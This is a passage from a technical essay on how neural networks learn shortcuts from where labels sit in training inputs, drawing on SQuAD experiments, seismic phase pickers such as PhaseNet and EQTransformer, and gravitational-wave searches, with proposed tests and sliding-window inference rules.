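The clearest experiment on label position used text. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models on SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. They trained only on the 28,263 questions whose answer was in the first sentence, then tested the models on questions with answers anywhere in the passage.

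BERT, a transformer widely used at the time, had an F1 score of 37.5%. F1 measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words. After training on a random sample of the same size, BERT scored 85.1%, so the smaller training set didn't cause the low score. BiDAF, an older network, fell from 70.5% to 27.9%. XLNet, a transformer with relative positional encodings, fell from 88.3% to 45.3%, so those encodings gave only limited protection.

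Ko and colleagues corrected this by training the main model together with one that used only position. Let p(o) be the main model's probability that the answer starts at position o, and b(o) a fixed weight based on how often answers occur there in training. During training, the loss applies to the combination

q(o) ∝ p(o) · b(o)^g

Because b already favours the first sentence, the main model gains little by favouring it too, and has to learn what position can't explain. After training, the user discards b and keeps p. In the simple version, g is always 1. In the learned-mixin version, a small added layer sets g for each example. The table gives BERT's F1 scores after training on first-sentence answers.

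| Training method | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.8% | 12.1% | 37.5% |
| Randomised position numbers | 80.7% | 34.6% | 50.5% |
| Position-only model, g = 1 | 87.1% | 18.7% | 42.2% |
| Position-only model, learned g | 85.2% | 79.8% | 81.6% |

The large difference between the last two rows probably comes from how strongly b favours the first sentence, because a weak position-only model leaves most of the bias for the main model to learn. Every training answer was in the first sentence, but Ko and colleagues set log b to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so b was only 2.7 times as large there. The learned g averaged 7.4, which raises that ratio to almost 1,700.

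On the full SQuAD training set, the correction with learned g changed BERT's score only from 88.6% to 88.4%. The correction recovered less of the lost performance on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, where it raised the score after first-sentence training from 28.0% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the full, larger set gave 69.9%.

Shuffling the sentences in each training passage brought BERT to 81.9% on SQuAD, slightly better than the position-only correction. Ko and colleagues advise against shuffling because it destroys the connections between sentences. Random windowing avoids this problem in time series because it moves the event without scrambling the recording. The position-only correction is therefore most useful where the recording is too short for random windowing to spread the events across positions.

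For a picker, b would be the training set's offset distribution, the same histogram used for the position-only baseline. The correction described earlier, which divides a trained model's output by that distribution, assumes that the model has learned the distribution accurately. The joint method is meant to keep the model from learning it. Neither method provides examples of events at offsets that never occur in training, so the model still has to generalise to those offsets.

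The closest use of the method on data with a time axis is in video moment retrieval. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Debiasing Temporal Sentence Grounding in Video*, added two branches to a network called VSLNet, one using only the video and the other only the query. In training, the branches' outputs scale the main model's output, so examples that a branch can already solve have less influence. On Charades, with an overlap threshold of 0.7, the query-only model's score fell from 17.9% on familiar positions to 6.0% on rare ones, and the video-only model's fell from 20.3% to 7.0%. The uncorrected VSLNet fell proportionally less, from 41.1% to 28.9%. The branches therefore seem to capture mostly position, as intended.

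Zhang and colleagues report that the branches improved VSLNet on rare positions. They report the same for cutting background from the ends of the training videos, which works much like random windowing. But the branches can also capture valid evidence. If people really tend to leave a room late in a video, the query-only branch will learn that, and training will put less pressure on the main model to learn it.

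Later work on video has pursued both approaches. *A Closer Look at Debiased Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* describes a network that treats a moment's location as a confounder and tries to remove its effect, while *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025) spreads the training moments over more positions. No one seems to have tried training a seismic picker alongside a position-only model.

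### An experiment with planted offsets

A reader could test it, and measure the shortcut itself, with public earthquake data. The experiment uses 30-second windows and needs traces with full coverage, like the two California traces described earlier. The reader should keep only stations where S follows P within 5 seconds, roughly those within 40 km, so that both waves fit in every window. The same traces then supply four training sets:

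| Training set | P offset | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5–10 s | Plants the shortcut |
| Late | 20–25 s | Plants the opposite shortcut |
| Spread | 5–25 s | Control without clustering |
| Early, with position-only model | 5–10 s | Tests the correction |

Only the start of the window should differ between the sets. Noise windows should have dummy event times drawn from the same distribution as the real ones, and each trace should be scaled by one fixed factor rather than normalised window by window. All the traces from one earthquake should go into the same split. Validation windows should follow the same cutting rule as the training windows, because a developer who hadn't noticed the clustering would have only windows cut that way.

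Each test arrival then appears in two windows, once at an early offset and once at a late one. Let E be the share of picks within half a second of the analyst's for the model trained on early offsets, and L the share for the model trained on late ones. The cost of an unfamiliar position is

½ [(E at early − E at late) + (L at late − L at early)]

Suppose the early model scores 95% at early offsets and 80% at late ones, while the late model scores 93% at late offsets and 78% at early ones. Each model loses 15 percentage points at the other model's offsets, so the average loss is 15 points. Late windows hold less signal after P and may be harder for any model. If this difficulty affects both models equally, it raises the early model's loss and lowers the late model's by the same amount. The late model is needed so that averaging the two losses cancels the effect.

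Two controls show whether the experiment works. In the first, two models are trained on the spread set from different random starting weights, and their scores are compared using the same formula. The result should be close to zero, and repeating the comparison several times shows how much it varies by chance. The second control repeats the experiment with a network whose dense layer outputs the arrival time as a single number. Such a network can easily learn position, so if its result is also close to zero, something is probably wrong with the windows or the code.

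For the correction, b can't be zero outside the 5–10 second range, because its logarithm would be infinite. Spreading 1% of the probability evenly over the whole window solves this and still makes offsets in that range about 600 times as likely as the others. To apply the correction to PhaseNet, the reader would first have to rescale the P curve to sum to 1 over the window.

The test is worth repeating with increasing amounts of recorded noise, because weak evidence could explain a drop in performance on faint arrivals but not on clear ones. PhaseNet's performance should drop little on clear arrivals because its effective receptive field is short, while a network with recurrent or attention layers could show a much larger drop.

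## What happens on continuous recordings

A monitoring agency doesn't know in advance where the earthquakes are in a recording, so it has to run its model over all of it. In sliding-window inference, the software cuts a window of length W, applies the model, moves forward by a step h and repeats. If h is shorter than W, neighbouring windows share a fraction 1 − h/W of their data, called the overlap.

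When software cuts a continuous recording into windows of length W that start every h seconds, an event appears in W/h windows on average, at offsets h seconds apart. At Ridgecrest, the P wave reached station CCC 11,999.4 seconds into the day. If the software cuts 60-second windows end to end from midnight, P falls 59.4 seconds into its window and S falls in the next one. With steps of 42 seconds (30% overlap), P appears in one window, at 29.4 seconds. With steps of 10 seconds, it appears in six, at 9.4, 19.4, 29.4, 39.4, 49.4 and 59.4 seconds. Earthquake times are unrelated to window start times, so over many earthquakes every offset is equally common, regardless of where events fell in the training windows.

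### How much overlap a narrow band needs

Suppose a model detects an event only when its offset lies in a band of width b. A window start must then fall within a particular stretch of length b before the event. Since the starts are h apart, this happens for a share

min(1, b/h)

of events. The table gives the result for a 60-second window and a model that detects P only from 5 to 15 seconds after the start.

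| Overlap | Step | Windows per day | P arrivals detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 s | 1,440 | 17% |
| 30% | 42 s | 2,057 | 24% |
| 50% | 30 s | 2,880 | 33% |
| 75% | 15 s | 5,760 | 67% |
| 83% | 10 s | 8,640 | 100% |

The missed arrivals would also tend to come from the same earthquakes. P waves reach neighbouring stations within a few seconds of each other, so if the software divides every station's data into windows starting at midnight, the arrivals fall at similar positions in those windows. The catalogue would then lose whole earthquakes, not just scattered picks.

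### The Alpine Fault test

The band in this example comes from a test of EQTransformer in New Zealand. In *Implementation and Testing of EQTransformer to Detect Microseismicity Near the Alpine Fault*, Pita-Sllim, Townend and Chamberlain (2023) compared the model's output with a high-quality, long-term catalogue of small earthquakes to find settings suited to data from more than 80 stations near the fault. They concluded that large overlaps between windows are important, and attributed this to the training data, in which the P wave mostly arrives 5 to 15 seconds after the start of the trace.

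Of EQTransformer's picks, 92% were within 0.25 seconds of the manual ones. This figure doesn't count arrivals the model missed. A model that detected P arrivals only when they came 5 to 15 seconds into the window could also reach 92% while missing most earthquakes.

The explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from the training data. Isolating the cause would require training a second EQTransformer on the same earthquakes with evenly spread offsets, then running both models with the same overlaps.

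A strict 10-second band is too severe, because Mousavi and colleagues cyclically shifted just under half of EQTransformer's training windows. If every P arrival originally fell between 5 and 15 seconds, about 59% were still there after shifting, and the other 41% were spread over the remaining 50 seconds. Each second in that band therefore had about seven times as many training arrivals as each second outside it.

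By Bayes' rule, a network that had learned these frequencies would divide the odds of an arrival by about seven outside the band. A clear arrival that scores 0.9 inside the band would score 0.56 outside it, still well above the P threshold of 0.3 that Mousavi and colleagues used on continuous data. A fainter arrival would drop from 0.6 to 0.17, and the software would discard it. The preference for the band could be stronger if the network detects the splices that cyclic shifting leaves.

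Results from Japan also suggest that clear arrivals are fairly unlikely to be missed because of their position in the window. Mousavi and colleagues ran EQTransformer with 30% overlap on six weeks of data from 18 stations, recorded after the 2000 Tottori earthquake. Their catalogue of 21,092 earthquakes included almost all of those that the Japan Meteorological Agency had reported. If the model could pick arrivals only within a strict band of window positions, and windows started at the same times at every station, it would have missed most of the agency's earthquakes. Even if the windows at each station had started at unrelated times, only about two thirds of the earthquakes would have had P picks at four or more stations.

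The Tottori and Alpine Fault results are compatible. The agency's earthquakes at Tottori were mostly larger than the ones that only EQTransformer found, so the Tottori result doesn't show how many faint arrivals the model missed. The Alpine Fault test concerned small earthquakes, where a learned preference for early offsets should matter most.

But overlap can help even if a model has no preferred offset. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of detecting a faint arrival in any window that contains it, regardless of its position, and the outcomes are independent across windows. With 42-second steps, the arrival appears in one or two windows, and the overall chance of detection is 39%. With 10-second steps, it appears in six, and the chance rises to 88%. More detections at higher overlap therefore don't prove that a model has learned where arrivals usually occur in training windows.

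The tester can check by plotting the detection rate for catalogued arrivals against their offset within the window. A preference learned from STEAD would appear as a peak at 5 to 15 seconds. If no catalogue exists, the tester can run the model on non-overlapping windows and plot the offsets of its picks. Real arrivals should be spread evenly, apart from any loss near the edges, so a peak at 5 to 15 seconds would be suspicious.

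### Picks that change with the window

Park, Beroza and Ellsworth (2022) had already found, in *Caution*, that a small change to a picker's input, such as a different window start or different preprocessing, can change its output substantially. They call this prediction inconsistency, and it means the same recording can give different sets of picks. They demonstrated it on the early part of the 2019 Ridgecrest sequence, comparing the results with catalogues made by template matching, which searches for repeats of known waveforms. The choice of windows affected the numbers of both true and false picks, and so how complete and reliable the resulting catalogue was. Conventional triggers based on short-term and long-term averages don't have this problem.

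Mousavi and colleagues had noticed what may be a related problem in three older pickers, GPD, PpkNet and Yews, whose errors on P arrivals clustered at scattered values instead of forming a single peak. They suggested that the cause was either the moving-window scheme or training that made the pickers sensitive to arrival times at particular points, but they couldn't tell which.

A timing preference and aliasing can both make a score depend on the window, but they should produce different patterns. A preference learned from broadly clustered offsets should vary over seconds and stay at the same place in the window. Aliasing can change the score from one sample to the next, in a pattern that repeats every 256 samples (2.56 seconds) in PhaseNet. Park, Beroza and Ellsworth's finding that small changes in the input can have large effects fits aliasing better, although a network can be sensitive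 to small changes for other reasons.

To separate the repeating part of the variation in scores from any slow trend with offset, a tester can take one arrival, start the window at every sample over a range of 20 or 30 seconds, and record the score at the arrival each time. For PhaseNet, averaging the scores over each run of 256 consecutive starts removes the repeating part and leaves the trend. The repeating part can be recovered by averaging the scores from starts 256 samples apart. The tester should scale every window by the same factor so that normalisation doesn't also change the scores.

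The step between windows can also hide aliasing. If PhaseNet's windows start exactly 15.36 seconds apart, which is six times its total downsampling stride of 2.56 seconds, an arrival has the same alignment with the downsampling in every window. The windows may then give consistent scores that would change if they all started half a second later.

Park, Delbridge and Shelly (2024), in *Making Phase-Picking Neural Networks More Consistent and Interpretable*, filled each training batch with successively shifted copies of a single waveform and added an antialiasing filter to the layers that downsample and upsample the signal. They made these changes to one of the most widely used pickers and tested it on recordings of the Ridgecrest sequence from 4 to 16 July 2019.

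The shifted batches alone made the picker significantly more consistent. With the filter as well, its scores rose and fell with the signal-to-noise ratio, so raising the threshold should remove the least reliable picks first. Existing pickers' scores often have little to do with how clear the arrival is, so a higher threshold can remove good picks and keep bad ones.

The filter helped, which suggests aliasing was part of the problem. The effect of the shifted batches is harder to interpret, because training on many offsets should reduce both aliasing and any timing preference. Random windowing over the same range would have the same average training loss, so much of the gain may come from the variety of shifts rather than from putting them in one batch.

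### A narrow band that does no harm

Gravitational-wave astronomers also search continuous recordings for short events, in their case the brief signals that black-hole mergers produce in the LIGO detectors. A narrow training band can be harmless, as it was for one of their networks. *MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) describes a challenge in which six search programs looked for simulated mergers in a month of data. One entry, CNN-Coinc, used a 4-second window, and in training the merger was always 2.9 to 3.1 seconds after the window's start.

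This band covers only 5% of the window, compared with 17% in the EQTransformer example. But CNN-Coinc moved its window by only about 0.1 seconds at a time, so every merger fell inside the band in about two windows. It doesn't matter if the network misses the merger in the other 38 or so windows that contain it. The size of the step relative to the band determines whether every event falls inside the band at least once. CNN-Coinc's step was half the width of its band, while 30% overlap gives EQTransformer a step more than four times the width of its band.

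CNN-Coinc was not a strong entry, however. In real detector noise, with a threshold that allowed 100 false alarms a month, it detected mergers out to 56% of the distance reached by PyCBC, a conventional search that compares the data with a large set of simulated signals. With a threshold that allowed only one false alarm a month, it detected none. The challenge didn't vary the position of mergers in training, so we can't tell whether the narrow band contributed to this weak performance. The step was small enough for every merger to appear at an offset used in training, so missed offsets don't explain it.

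Networks have since overtaken PyCBC on this test. Nagarajan and Messenger (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, built a search called Sage that found about 11.2% more signals than PyCBC in the same real noise, at a rate of one false alarm a month. They list 11 biases that can weaken such networks, including too few long signals in training and too little variety in the noise. None concerns the merger's position in the window, which would make sense if searches move their windows in steps so small that position doesn't matter.

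### Why scores on fixed windows don't carry over

Fine steps solve the problem of unfamiliar offsets, but they make a test score on separate windows harder to interpret. Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019) explain in *Convolutional neural networks* why such scores don't transfer to a continuous stream, and several of their reasons apply equally to earthquakes.

Events are much rarer in continuous recordings than in training data. *RECOVAR* (2024), a study of earthquake detection, divides three months of data from 17 stations around the Sea of Marmara into 60-second pieces and keeps the middle 30 seconds of each. Only 3,291 of the 2,075,648 resulting windows, or 0.16%, contain a P arrival. A detector that found all of these but flagged 1% of the noise windows would raise about 20,700 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of earthquake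 and noise windows, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

Cutting windows without regard to the earthquakes also spreads the arrivals evenly across the test windows, so a model can't gain from learning where arrivals usually fall in its training windows. But a monitoring agency couldn't use the same test windows, because they leave out half of the recording.

When windows overlap, the error rate per window also doesn't determine the number of false alarms per day. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of 60-second noise windows. Without overlap, that is 1.4 false alarms a day. With 10-second steps, the detector flags 8.6 windows a day. That amounts to 1.4 separate false alarms if each disturbance sets off all six windows that contain it, but 8.6 if each sets off only one.

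A sliding window will also contain partial events, which have no obvious label. Gebhard and colleagues give the example of a network whose successive outputs are 1-1-0-1-1-0-1, with a merger near the middle. Someone has to decide whether this is one detection, several, or one with false alarms around it, and the answer may depend on the step and window length.

Their last reason is the positional shortcut. Earlier researchers had trained networks on windows with the merger near the end, partly to avoid incomplete signals. In one case, the merger was always in the last quarter of a one-second window. Gebhard and colleagues warn that a network with dense layers may learn to detect strong, fast oscillations in that region and ignore the rest of the signal. They present this as a risk, not a measured result.

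The gravitational-wave challenge avoided most of these problems by scoring lists of events instead of windows. Each program had to return the times of its detections, with a ranking value and a timing tolerance for each. Schäfer and colleagues ran each program on a month of noise without any simulated mergers, counted the detections above each threshold and divided by the length of the recording. This gives the number of false alarms per month, whatever window or step the program uses. The method is harder to apply to earthquake recordings, because a correct detection of an unlabelled earthquake would count as a false alarm.

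### Corrections at inference

Users of a trained picker often can't retrain it, but they can change how they run it. The simplest change is to overlap the windows more, which takes more computing time. Mousavi and colleagues report that EQTransformer takes 23 minutes on one processor to process a month of data from one station. If that figure is for 30% overlap, moving the window in 10-second steps would take about 97 minutes. For a year of data from 80 stations, the total would rise from about 15 days to 64.

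Small steps require far more computation for models with narrow bands. In the benchmark by Münchmeyer and colleagues, the models with 4-second windows move in steps of 0.05 seconds, so they process every sample 80 times. CNN-Coinc processes each sample about 40 times, and EQTransformer with 10-second steps processes it six times. The computation was still manageable for CNN-Coinc, which took about three and a half hours to search a month of data on a computer with eight graphics cards.

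With more overlap, the software also has to combine several outputs for the same moment. It first lines them up by clock time. It can then accept an arrival if any window detects it, average the scores, or require detections in a minimum number of windows. Park, Beroza and Ellsworth suggest that requiring such a minimum, or using several models, could reduce inconsistency.

The best rule depends on why the windows disagree. The table compares five ways of running a model with 60-second windows. The windows in the first row don't overlap, and those in the other rows start 10 seconds apart. The calculation assumes that the windows' errors are independent.

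| Rule | Arrival detected only at offsets of 5–15 s | Arrival with a 70% chance of detection in each window | Noise with a 10% chance of a false pick in each window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 17% | 70% | 10% |
| Any of six windows | 100% | 99.9% | 47% |
| At least two of six | 0% | 99% | 11% |
| At least three of six | 0% | 93% | 1.6% |
| Only outputs for seconds 5–15 | 100% | 70% | 10% |

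Voting works well when the scores fluctuate at random, as in the third column. Requiring three votes detects more of these arrivals than a single window does, with far fewer false picks. But if the model detects an arrival only in a narrow band of window positions, voting removes the extra detections gained from overlapping the windows. Averaging has the same effect, because an arrival that scores 1 in one window and 0 in the other five averages 0.17, below the threshold of 0.3.

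Accepting a pick from any window recovers these arrivals, but it raises the share of noise that produces a false pick nearly fivefold. Both this increase and the gains from voting should be smaller in practice, because overlapping windows share most of their data and the model will often make the same mistake on them.

Smaller steps don't solve the problem with voting. With 2-second steps, an arrival detected only in the 10-second band would get five votes out of 30, but noise with a 10% chance of a false pick in each window would get three on average.

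The last row of the table extends the usual practice of discarding a few seconds at the edges of each window. The software keeps only the outputs for seconds 5 to 15 and moves the window by 10 seconds, so each moment of the recording gets one output, from a window in which its offset was common for arrivals in training. This takes as much computing as the other rules with six windows, but noise at any given moment can cause a false pick in only one of them. The advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table, because a network trained on arrivals in this band may also be more likely to pick noise there. The software would also have to keep S outputs from later in the window, since S can arrive many seconds after P.

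Disagreement between outputs can also indicate an unreliable pick. Han and colleagues tested this with PickNet, a network for picking waves from distant earthquakes. They made four picks for each arrival: one from the original data, and one each from averages over 13 time shifts, eight frequency filters and a set of rotations. They kept an arrival only if the standard deviation of the four picks was under half a second. This kept 75.7% of the picks from the original data, and the share of picks within half a second of the analyst's rose from 49.0% to 63.2%.

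These figures imply that the filter was quite selective. Only about 5% of the picks it removed were within half a second of the analyst's, and those made up about 2% of all picks that close. But the shifts were no longer than 1.5 seconds, and the windows were centred on the predicted arrival, so the test couldn't detect a preference for one part of the window. A filter of this kind also can't recover an arrival that the network missed in every copy.

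Some networks don't need overlapping windows. Gebhard and colleagues built theirs entirely from convolutions, with no dense layers, so it can process a recording of any length. If each output depends on r samples, a recording of n samples gives n − r + 1 outputs in a single pass, without the repeated calculations of a sliding window. They could also put the merger at the same place in every training example, because the network isn't sensitive to the merger's position.

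EQTransformer can't process an hour of data at once as it stands, because each of its outputs depends on the whole window. PhaseNet could in principle, because it is convolutional throughout, and it would then need zero padding only at the ends of the hour. The software would have to replace the normalisation of each 30-second window with one that keeps a single large earthquake from shrinking the rest of the hour's signal. Aliasing would remain, because each arrival would still have only one alignment with PhaseNet's downsampling, so starting the hour one second later could change the arrival's score.
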